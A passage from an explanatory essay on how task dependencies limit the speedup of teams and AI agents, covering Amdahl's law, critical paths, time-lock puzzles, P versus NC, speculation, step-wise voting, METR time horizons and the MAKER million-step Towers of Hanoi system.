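For Tempus, k is 1,000 and the sum is 2,316,257 steps. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each unit of ten. He has to make 111 units (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), which takes 1,174 steps. Tempus therefore takes 1,973 times as long.

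Simon compared the work Tempus and Hora lose in an interrupted attempt, when he should have compared the work in an average attempt, finished or not. Tempus loses about 100 steps to each interruption and Hora about five, so Simon included a factor of 20. But Hora completes nine attempts in ten, and each of those takes ten steps. Hora's average attempt therefore takes 9.6 steps, compared with about 100 for Tempus, so the factor should have been a little over ten.

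The same sum with T = 2 applies to fair coins when a worker sees each tail at once but must then start again from the first coin. For 100 coins, it gives about 2 × 2^100 tosses. A worker who sees the result only at the end of each run needs 100 × 2^100 tosses, so noticing failures early makes the task 50 times as fast. Keeping the heads as well reduces the total to 200 tosses, which makes the task faster by a further factor of about 10^28.

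Tempus would need about 9,000 extra watchmakers to produce a watch as soon as Hora does alone. This assumes that each builds a separate watch by Tempus's method, with a separate telephone, and that they all stop as soon as one watch is complete. None of them could finish in fewer than 1,000 steps, because each must still add 1,000 pieces one after another. Hora's design could also make much better use of helpers, because a hundred people could build the hundred small units at the same time.

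Simon also applied the story to mathematics. He described the search for a proof as a walk through a maze, and said that a partial result is like Hora's stable unit if people can recognise it as progress towards the theorem. His other example was a larger version of the clicking lock, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. The clicks turn a joint task into a separable one, and cut the average search from about fifty billion billion settings to about 500. Ten people turning one dial each would finish after about 91 tries on average, rather than 50, because they must wait for the last dial.

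Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes a system, MAKER, that turns a joint task into an ordered one. It completed over a million steps without an error by having AI agents vote on each step.

In Pfaffelhuber's game, the player keeps heads but loses if a round has none. The question is how likely the player is to win, and there are no extra workers, but the game shows how much keeping results can help. With fair coins, the player wins half the time, whether there are two coins or a hundred. A player who had to get a hundred heads in a single toss would win about once in 10^30 games.

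### Where the coin model misleads

When steps differ in difficulty, the maximum speedup for a task done in a fixed order is the average number of attempts that a step needs. Suppose 99 of the 100 steps are fair coins, but an attempt at the remaining one succeeds only one time in a thousand. A lone worker needs 1,198 rounds on average, 1,000 of them for the hard step, so the maximum speedup is just under 12. A hundred workers need only about 110 rounds, a speedup of 11, so a few very hard steps can make a team worthwhile even if most steps are easy. The average success rate is the wrong average to use here, because it is just under a half and would suggest a maximum speedup of only about 2.

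If the same steps can be done in any order, reassigning workers matters much more. With one worker permanently assigned to each step, the team needs about 1,000 rounds, and 99 workers are idle for nearly all of that time. If those workers join the hard step when they finish their own, the task takes about 14 rounds.

Steps also differ in length, and so do attempts at the same step. A team can't finish an any-heads task faster than the shortest possible run, and the same limit applies to each step of an ordered task. If each of 100 ordered steps takes ten hours on average and at least one hour, one worker needs 1,000 hours on average and no team can finish in less than 100, so a team can be at most ten times as fast as one worker.

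If the steps could be done in parallel, with one worker on each, the task would take as long as the slowest worker. Variation in how long attempts take therefore slows a team that needs all of its attempts to succeed, though it helps a team that needs only one.

In the model, everyone also knows how many steps there are. In research, often nobody does. There may be several routes to the result, and a step may succeed and still lead nowhere. Suppose one route has 60 steps and the other 140, each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success, and nobody can tell the routes apart beforehand. A lone worker who picks a route at random needs 200 rounds on average. A large team can put plenty of workers on both and finish the short one in 60 rounds. That is a speedup of 3.3, although no team could gain more than a factor of 2 on either route alone. The extra gain comes from choosing the route, which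 is an any-heads task even though each route is an ordered all-heads task. This gain disappears if there is only one route or if everybody starts on the same one.

Finally, a verifier can accept a wrong result, whereas anyone can see whether a coin has landed heads. If one accepted step in a hundred is wrong, and the errors are independent, only about 37% of 100-step chains are entirely correct. Extra workers who take the first accepted result at each step finish the chain sooner, but the chain is no more likely to be correct.

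## How do dependencies limit the speedup of a mixed task, and can the limit be moved?

The simplest way to describe a task that mixes separable and ordered parts is to ask what share of the work a team can divide. Suppose one worker needs time 1 for the whole task. Workers can split a fraction f of it equally among themselves, but only one of them at a time can work on the rest. A team of n then needs 1-f for the ordered part and f/n for the shared part, so the speedup is

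S(n) = 1/((1-f) + f/n).

This is *Amdahl's law*, after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who argued in 1967 that machines with many processors would disappoint for this reason.

If a task takes one worker 100 days and f = 0.95, five days of the work must be done in order. A hundred workers finish the other 95 days' work in 0.95 days, so the whole task takes 5.95 days, a speedup of 16.8. A thousand workers reach a speedup of 19.6. No team can exceed 20, because the five ordered days always remain. This limit, 1/(1-f), drops quickly as the ordered share grows. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that is 80% shareable, where four processors give a speedup of 2.5 and no number of processors can give more than 5.

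Once a team is large, shortening the ordered part of the task saves more time than adding workers. In the example, going from 100 workers to 200 saves about half a day, while halving the ordered part saves two and a half days.

John Gustafson, of Sandia National Laboratories, replied in 1988 that people who get more processors usually use them to solve a larger problem, such as a weather forecast on a finer grid. Suppose a team of 100 works for 100 days and spends five of them on ordered work and 95 on shared work. A lone worker would need 5 + 95 × 100 = 9,505 days to do the same, so the speedup is 95. Amdahl's formula also gives 95, because the ordered part is only 0.05% of the work in the larger task.

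Gustafson's reply helps people who can use the larger task, but not someone waiting for one particular result. Liang (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. Extra agents can handle more routine work in the same time, but they don't speed up the decisions that need a person's judgement. If such decisions make up 30% of the work and are made one at a time, the speedup can't exceed about 3.3 times.

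### Work and critical path

A single fraction describes a project's dependencies only crudely. Suppose a project has six separate chains of ten one-day steps each. Of the 60 steps, 54 have to wait for another step, so the project looks 90% ordered, and Amdahl's law with f = 0.1 would limit the speedup to about 1.1. But six workers who take one chain each finish in ten days, six times as fast as one worker.

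The dependency graph gives a better account of the limit. Let W be the total work and C the length of the critical path, both in days, and suppose each step takes one worker a fixed time. A team of n does at most n days' work per day, so it needs at least W/n days. It also needs at least C days, so the task takes at least the larger of W/n and C.

The time needed also has an upper limit, provided that nobody stands idle while a step is ready to start. This is easy to show when every step takes one day. On busy days, all n workers have a step to do. On slack days, at least one worker has nothing to do, so every ready step must already be under way. Those steps include the first step of each longest remaining chain, so every slack day shortens the longest remaining chain by a day, and there can be at most C slack days. If there are s slack days, the team finishes at least s steps on them, leaving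 at most W-s steps for the busy days. The team finishes n steps on each busy day, so there are at most (W-s)/n busy days. The total, s + (W-s)/n, is largest when s = C, so the team needs at most C + (W-C)/n days.

For 60 one-day steps with a longest chain of ten, the speedup can't exceed 60/10 = 6. The limits, rounded to whole days, are:

| Workers | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 days | 60 days |
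| 2 | 30 days | 35 days |
| 6 | 10 days | 18 days |
| 12 | 10 days | 14 days |
| 60 | 10 days | 10 days |

A team of 12 takes between 10 and 14 days, depending partly on the shape of the graph. If the steps form six chains of ten, the team takes 10 days, and half the workers have nothing to do. If instead nine steps come one after another and the other 51 all wait for the ninth, the team needs nine days for the first nine steps and five for the rest, and no plan can finish in less than 14.

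The rest depends on which steps the workers do first. Suppose a task has one chain of ten steps and 50 steps that depend on nothing. If one worker starts the chain on the first day, the team finishes in ten days. If everybody begins with the other 50, the chain starts on the fifth day and the team finishes on the fourteenth. Even with careless scheduling, the work takes at most C + (W-C)/n, which is never more than twice the lower limit.

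The mathematician Ronald Graham showed in the 1960s that an extra worker can delay the finish. In his example, a three-day step must come before a nine-day step, a two-day step must come before four steps of four days each, and two more two-day steps can be done at any time. Workers take the first ready step on a list, and the nine-day step is at the bottom. Three workers finish in 12 days. With four workers, the two-day steps finish sooner, so all four of the four-day steps become ready before the nine-day step does. Each worker takes one, the nine-day step starts three days later than before, and the work takes 15 days. Moving the nine-day step to the top of the list brings the time back to 12 days, the length of the critical path.

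When attempts can fail, idle workers can also join the attempts at whichever step is holding up the rest.

### When a larger team finishes later

So far we have assumed that workers spend no time talking to each other. Fred Brooks explained late software projects by arguing that workers do need this time, and that the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. The number of pairs rises from 45 in a team of ten to 4,950 in a team of a hundred.

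Go back to the task with five ordered days and 95 shared ones, and suppose that every pair of workers must spend a tenth of a day talking. Each worker then loses 0.1 × (n-1) days, and the team needs

5 + 95/n + 0.1 × (n-1) days.

Ten workers finish in 15.4 days, and the fastest team size, 31, finishes in 11.1. A hundred workers take 15.9 days, longer than ten, and a thousand take 105 days, longer than one worker alone. Amdahl's law, which leaves out the time spent talking, would predict just over five days for a thousand workers.

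The best team size balances the last two terms and is close to the square root of 95/0.1. If all of a task is shareable, a task four times as large therefore calls for a team twice as large and takes about twice as long. Liang also finds that the time grows with the square root of the task's size, in a model of people who each direct AI agents. Liang concludes that the best team gets smaller as the agents improve, because each person's larger output needs more coordination. In the formula above, the best team similarly shrinks from 31 members to ten if the work becomes ten times as fast and the conversations don't. Liang's simulations rely on the model's own assumptions, so they confirm the algebra but are not evidence about real teams.

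Workers don't all have to talk to one another. Suppose they report in pairs, one member of each pair then reports for both, and so on up a tree, with each level taking a tenth of a day. A hundred workers need seven levels and finish in about 6.7 days. A thousand need ten levels and finish in 6.1 days. The way a team of a thousand shares information can therefore alone determine whether it is slower than a single worker or 16 times as fast.

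### Is the order in the task or in the method?

A dependency graph describes one way of doing a task. Another way may have a much shorter critical path, as in an example from school arithmetic.

To add 2,547 and 7,456 on paper, you start with the rightmost column. Seven and six make 13, so you carry one to the next column. There, four, five and the carry make ten, so you carry one again. Each column seems to have to wait for the one on its right, so adding 64 columns would take 64 steps in sequence.

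But every column can do some of its work without waiting. If its two digits add up to ten or more, it sends a carry regardless of what arrives from the right. If they add up to eight or less, it never sends one. If they add up to exactly nine, it passes on whatever it receives. In the example, the rightmost column sends a carry and the other three pass it on.

Two neighbouring columns together also behave in one of these three ways. If the left column passes carries on, the pair behaves like the right column, and otherwise it behaves like the left. Workers can therefore combine single columns into pairs, pairs into fours and fours into eights. For 64 columns, they need one round to classify the columns, six to work out every carry and one to add the digits, or eight rounds instead of 64. A million columns would need 22. Computer processors add numbers in much the same way, using a method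 engineers call *carry look-ahead*.

The same doubling works for running totals, which computer scientists call *prefix sums*. Suppose eight workers hold the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, and each needs the total of all the numbers up to and including their own. In the first round, each worker adds their left neighbour's number to their own. In the second, each adds the number now held two places to the left, and in the third, the number now held four places to the left.

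| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Round 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Round 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 17 | 22 |
| Round 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 25 | 31 |

This takes three rounds instead of seven, but 17 additions instead of seven. For a thousand numbers it takes ten rounds and about 9,000 additions. A lone worker should use the old method, since the new one shortens the critical path by adding work.

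In both cases, workers can combine two steps before anyone knows what number will enter the first. This is possible for many other chains. Suppose a calculation has a hundred lines, and each line multiplies the result of the line above by one fixed number and adds another. "Multiply by 3 and add 1" followed by "multiply by 2 and add 5" is the same as "multiply by 6 and add 7", whatever the starting number. A hundred people can therefore combine the hundred lines into one in seven rounds. The order holds the team back only when the combined instruction is no easier to carry out than the separate lines.

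### A chain that nobody has shortened

Repeated squaring seems to be such a case. Each step squares the current number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number N. Two steps combine into raising the starting number to the fourth power, and t steps into raising it to the power 2^t. But the quickest known way to compute that power is to square t times, so combining the steps saves no time.

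Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can find the result without doing every squaring. Let N be 77, which is 7 × 11, and start from 2. Squaring ten times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows the factors can calculate (7-1) × (11-1) = 60, and the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat after every 60 steps. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4, or 16.

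Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used this in 1996 to design the *time-lock puzzle*, a way to lock a message until a future time. The sender picks two large primes, multiplies them to get N, uses the shortcut to find the result of trillions of squarings, and locks the message with that result. Everyone else has to do the squarings. A reader with a thousand computers should unlock the message no sooner than a reader with one equally fast computer.

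In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of this kind for the 35th birthday of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings with a 616-digit N, and Rivest expected it to take about 35 years to solve, allowing for faster computers. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it after 20 years, in April 2019, by running one core of an ordinary processor for about three and a half years. A team led by the engineer Simon Peffers was then a few weeks from finishing on a specially programmed chip, which needed about two months in total.

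Fabrot's computer and the chip both did every squaring, the computer at about 700,000 a second and the chip at about 15 million. Much of the chip's speed came from doing the many small multiplications inside each squaring at the same time and delaying the carries. Rivest misjudged how fast a single step could become, but as far as anyone knows, the steps must still be done one after another, as he claimed.

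The puzzle is also weak because anyone who factors N can take the shortcut, and many computers can share the work of factoring. A fast factoring method would let everybody replace the 35-year chain with a short calculation. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* reports rumours that AI laboratories have found such a method for large numbers. By late November 2026, nobody had publicly factored a 2,048-bit number, about the size of Rivest's, although the 862-bit RSA-260 was factored in September. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that AI companies have also privately told the US government of new weaknesses in current encryption, but which kinds of encryption they affect isn't public.

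### Can anyone prove that order is unavoidable?

When many people look for a shortcut and fail, that is some evidence that none exists. Computer scientists have strengthened this evidence by showing that, for thousands of problems, a shortcut for any one would give a shortcut for all the others.

*P* is the class of problems that one computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. *NC* is the part of P that many processors working together can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. The number of processors may grow as a fixed power of the size itself. For an input of a million digits, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so the time might be 20 rounds, or 400, instead of a million. Addition, for example, is in NC.

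A problem in P is *P-complete* if every other problem in P can be translated into it, and the translation is itself quick to do in parallel. A very fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give such a method for all of P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which Richard Ladner proved P-complete in 1975. Someone gets a diagram of connected logic gates and the values that go in, and must find the value that comes out. One worker can simply take the gates in order. Since any run of a computer program can be drawn as a circuit of this kind, a way to jump ahead in every circuit would be a way to jump ahead in every program. (Five years later Ladner and Michael Fischer published a general method for prefix sums, so he worked on both sides of the question.)

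Nobody has found such a way, and nearly all specialists believe that P and NC are different, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved it. Researchers have proved only much weaker limits for ordinary circuits. If each gate combines two values, an answer that depends on a million inputs needs at least 20 layers of gates, because each layer can at most double the number of inputs that a value depends on.

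A P-complete problem could still allow a large speedup, such as from a million steps to a thousand. P-completeness is evidence only against keeping the number of steps within a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size as inputs grow. Repeated squaring is not known to be P-complete, so the time-lock puzzle rests on a separate conjecture.

In late 2026, AI companies published or announced several results on the limits of computing, but none answers this question. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes an Anthropic model's Lean-checked proof of Valiant's conjecture. The proof shows that additions and multiplications alone cannot compute the *permanent*, a certain sum of products of entries in a table of numbers, in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the table's size. The result concerns how much work a task takes, not whether the work must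 be done in order. Calculations of this type can often avoid a strict order. Leslie Valiant and three colleagues showed in 1983 that if a short calculation produces a polynomial of modest degree, a calculation with few layers and a manageable number of operations can also produce it. Their theorem does not cover repeated squaring, because each squaring doubles the degree.

An OpenAI preprint on multiplying matrices may contain a more relevant result for this question, a lower limit on the number of gates in a general circuit. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed in it an argument that any circuit that checks a list of n items for duplicates needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive number a. Other specialists have yet to confirm the argument. Earlier limits for comparable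 problems grew only in proportion to n. The new limit, if it holds, is only slightly above n, while separating P from NC would require ruling out every shallow circuit for some problem in P, including those with n^2 gates, n^100 gates or any other fixed power of n.

Widely held beliefs about hardness can also come into doubt. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that for some problems computers can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, and Williams and the two researchers who first proposed it are helping to organise an independent review. The comparison with P and NC is imperfect, because the hypothesis had prominent sceptics, including Williams, while few researchers doubt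 that P and NC differ. But if the disproofs hold, broad agreement about hardness deserves less weight as evidence than it did a year ago.

Proofs that work must be done in order do exist for settings where the rules limit who can know what. Wei (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequentiality in P*, considers a single token that must pass through N relays in order. Nobody can copy the token, and each relay reveals only a few bits about where it goes next. Wei proves that the delivery takes time proportional to N, whatever help is available. The proof depends on these restrictions. If a team could read every relay's instruction at the start, each worker could take one relay and look up where the token goes two relays later, then four, then eight, and ten rounds would cover about a thousand relays. Wei's result therefore doesn't separate P from NC, but it fits work such as laboratory experiments, where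 planning a trial requires the result of the previous one and nobody can look that result up in advance.

Other researchers still treat the difference between P and NC as an assumption. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) uses it to compare neural networks that read a text one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. If the update is linear, two updates combine into one of the same size, like two lines of the hundred-line calculation. If the update is nonlinear and the state can hold long enough numbers, no method can run the network efficiently in parallel unless P and NC are equal.

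### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Liu, Preechakul and colleagues apply this theory to AI. They argue that reasoning, decision making and predicting moving systems need more computation in sequence, and that adding computation in parallel can't replace it. They call a problem *parallel* if it can be solved by circuits whose width grows as a fixed power of the input's size and whose depth grows as a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. Every other problem is *inherently serial*. Their circuits include gates that take a majority vote of their inputs, but the class of parallel problems is still NC.

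Their example is balls bouncing in a box. With one ball, a formula for reflections gives its position in ten seconds without tracing each bounce. With five balls, a collision at step 47 happens only because earlier collisions sent two balls towards each other, and nobody knows a formula that skips those earlier steps.

The mathematics behind the claim concerns balls that bounce off each other and off suitably placed walls, rather than five balls in an empty box. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that such balls can act as the gates of a computer, so a method that could jump ahead for *every* arrangement of balls could also jump ahead for every program. We can infer little from this about any particular arrangement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can be serial in general while a parallel method handles most of the cases that occur in practice.

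The paper proves two new theorems. One concerns diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise from it in hundreds of steps. If the network that removes the noise has a fixed depth, and the number of independent features in the output stays fixed, the model can solve only problems that a constant-depth circuit could solve, no matter how many steps it takes. The other theorem constructs decision problems in which even a nearly optimal strategy is inherently serial.

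Liu and colleagues assume that P contains inherently serial problems. On the web page accompanying their paper, they call this "a belief, not a theorem" and add that their hypothesis would lose its basis if the belief were false.

The case for mathematical reasoning is weaker than the case for bouncing balls. Liu and colleagues point out that the solution to a school word problem has a dependency graph, in which each quantity follows from earlier ones, and that evaluating large graphs of this kind is P-complete. This similarity doesn't prove their case, though, and a word problem has only a handful of steps. They also cite experiments in which one long line of reasoning beat a majority vote over many short ones for the same amount of text. But voting loses most of the benefit of parallel attempts, as the coverage figures for MATH showed, so we can't tell from those experiments how a team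 with a reliable verifier would have done.

Liu and colleagues accept that for problems harder than P, the amount of searching matters more than the length of the chain. If P and NP differ, finding a proof of a given length is in general such a problem. A large team may therefore find more to do in a long search for a proof than in a long calculation.

When a chain of steps can't be shortened, there are still two ways to finish sooner without adding workers. One is to make each step faster, as Fabrot's rivals did, and Liu and colleagues recommend processors built for quick single steps. The other is to settle for a less detailed answer. Predicting where every molecule in a room will be in ten seconds means following the collisions, but predicting the room's temperature and pressure doesn't require knowing where each molecule is.

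### Starting from a guess

Workers can also start a later step early by guessing the result it needs. Computer scientists call this *speculation*. Lin and colleagues describe how a processor that reaches a fork in a program uses past patterns to predict which branch the program will take, and starts on that branch instead of waiting.

Suppose two steps take a day each. While one worker does the first, another guesses its result and starts the second. The guess is right with probability q, and checking it against the real result takes no time. If the guess is right, both steps are finished after one day. If it is wrong, someone has to redo the second step, and the two steps take two days. The average time is therefore 2 - q days instead of 2, and the average work is 3 - q worker-days instead of 2. With q = 0.8, the two steps take an average of 1.2 days and 2.2 worker-days of work.

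In a long chain, m workers can start the next m steps together, all but the first from a guess. The first step always counts. The second counts if the first guess was right, the third if the first two were right, and so on. The team therefore advances by an average of

1 + q + q^2 + ... + q^(m-1) = (1-q^m)/(1-q)

steps per round. This is the formula for the speedup of an any-heads task, with 1-q in place of p. An any-heads search ends at the first success, and a run of guesses ends at the first mistake.

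| Chance that a guess is right | Steps per round, 10 workers | Steps per round, 100 workers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |

Ten workers with q = 0.9 do about one and a half times as much work as a single careful worker. With q = 0.5, they do five times as much work but are only twice as fast. Wrong guesses create even more work if somebody has to undo their effects. In the two-step example, if undoing takes r days, speculation saves time on average only when q is above r/(1+r). When undoing takes as long as the step itself, the guess has to be right more than half the time.

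Language models are almost ideal for guessing ahead. They write one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on all those before it. But a small, fast model can often guess the next few, and the large model can check all of them at once in little more time than it takes to write one. If a guess is wrong, only that guess and the ones after it have to be discarded.

If a step has only a few possible results, a team can avoid guessing by starting the next step from each of them and keeping the work that began from the right one. With two possible results per step, three workers can cover two steps in a round and seven can cover three. Each further step roughly doubles the team, so ten steps take 1,023 workers. A team could instead guess a whole chain at once and check all its steps side by side, but Liu and colleagues note that the number of guesses needed also rises exponentially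 with the length of the chain. For Rivest's puzzle, each squaring has about 10^616 equally likely results, so q is practically zero.

Mathematicians also speculate when they prove a lemma by assuming an earlier one that nobody has proved yet. Here q is the chance that the earlier lemma is true as stated.

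## Can extra workers make a long chain of steps more reliable?

An unnoticed mistake, such as a false lemma, spoils every later result that depends on it. Suppose each step of a chain is right with probability r, independently of the others, and nobody can tell a right result from a wrong one. Then all k steps are right with probability r^k. With r = 0.99, a chain of 100 steps is right 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps is right about one time in 23,000.

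Extra workers can hardly speed up a chain of such easy steps, but they can make it much more reliable. If each worker gets a step right with probability r, and three workers do every step separately and adopt any answer that at least two of them give, the majority is right with probability r^3 + 3r^2(1-r). This is 0.9997 when r is 0.99, so a chain of 100 steps comes out right 97% of the time, compared with 37% for one worker. The chain still takes 100 rounds because the three work at the same time, but it requires three times as much work.

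| Workers voting on each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 3 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

A lone worker could do each step three times and take the majority answer. This would also make the chain 97% reliable, but it would take 300 rounds. So repetition makes the chain reliable, and the extra workers save time by doing the repeats in parallel.

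When the workers vote matters a great deal. If three workers each do the whole 100-step chain and vote only on their final answers, the vote gives the right answer about 45% of the time, assuming that wrong answers never match and that the workers pick one at random if all three differ. With 1,000 steps, it would take tens of thousands of workers before two of them were likely to reach the right answer.

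### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

Real tasks don't have a known number of equally reliable steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

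The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. This is r^k with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so an agent with a horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with chance (1/2)^(t/h). For example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord took the pattern as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

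The half-life curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated these horizons at 15 minutes and 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the 80% horizons of the models it tested were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

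In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. The parameter was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

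The two curves agree at the 50% horizon and differ everywhere else. For an agent with a horizon of eight hours, they give:

| | Constant rate | Shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 16-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Longest task with 80% success | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Longest task with 99% success | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |

The last row is little more than a guess. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull but gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

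A falling curve of this kind also doesn't show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of four hours. The agent completes 48% of two-hour tasks. A single constant rate would predict 23% for four-hour tasks and 5% for eight-hour ones, but the agent completes 28% and 13%. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall because most of the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it can't be ruled out, because even a failure rate that rises during every task can produce the curves that METR and Hamilton fitted.

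Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, two successes in a row on a two-hour task are as likely as one success on a four-hour task (28% in the example). Two successes should be rarer than that if the rate falls during a task, and more common if it rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For five leading models in METR's older set of tasks, two successes were more common than they would be at a constant rate. In the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which METR's data can't confirm. Zhao adds that the apparent rise may only mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty, and that settling the matter would take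 experiments with the same task at several lengths.

METR's figures for GPT-5 support the looser reading. METR runs the model six times on each task. On tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each run, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of tasks. Many of the failures that look like bad luck on long tasks therefore come from particular tasks that the model can't do.

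### How long are the tasks that agents can finish?

Measured horizons have grown so quickly that METR has had trouble keeping up. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), published in April, gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On November 20 it released an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

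A computer can score most of these tasks. The update also included work that needs judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

The tasks that agents can manage are also much shorter in ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's figures that horizons on real work are shorter than METR's chart suggests and are growing much more slowly.

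OpenAI's figures don't fit a single half-life either. If they did, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would mean about 21% on the longer ones, but OpenAI found 35%. But the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These differences could explain the slow decline even if the failure rate stayed constant during each task.

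### A million moves without a mistake

If an agent fails on long tasks because small errors accumulate, one remedy is to divide the task into very short steps and vote on each. MAKER, a system from Cognizant's AI laboratory and UT Austin, uses this method with the shortest possible steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves, and 20 disks require 1,048,575.

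Language models working alone had usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, and almost never with many more. Even a model that makes only one mistake in a thousand moves has less than one chance in 10^455 of getting just over a million right in a row.

MAKER gives each move to a new agent. The agent receives only the method for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and must return the next move and the resulting position. Meyerson and colleagues kept the input short because models become less reliable as it grows.

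Several agents answer the same question independently, and voting continues until one answer is a fixed number of votes ahead of every other. With a margin of three, a 3-0 vote settles the step, while a 3-1 vote needs at least one more. Meyerson and colleagues calculate reliability in the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

Let d be the margin. For every order of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which each right vote becomes a wrong one and each wrong vote a right one, so that the wrong answer wins. The winning answer always has exactly d more votes than the other, so the first order is (r/(1-r))^d times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with chance

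r^d / (r^d + (1-r)^d).

With r = 0.99, a margin of three votes leaves about one mistake in 970,000 moves, which gives a 34% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. A margin of four raises this chance to 99%. Each extra vote in the margin makes mistakes 99 times rarer, so a chain 99 times as long needs only one more vote in the margin. The margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps k, and the total number of votes grows as k log k. Since agents can vote at the same time, the time grows only in proportion to k.

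The saving depends on dividing the task into small pieces. If each agent makes several moves in a row, two votes agree only when the whole sequences match, and long sequences rarely do. By the paper's formula, with r = 0.99 and the same margin, the task is about 2.7 times as expensive when each agent makes 100 moves as when each makes one, and about 23,000 times as expensive when each makes 1,000.

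Meyerson and colleagues first tried several models on random samples of moves. Small, cheap models made about as few mistakes as more advanced ones, and mistakes did not become more common as the number of disks rose. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and calculated that a margin of three would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run.

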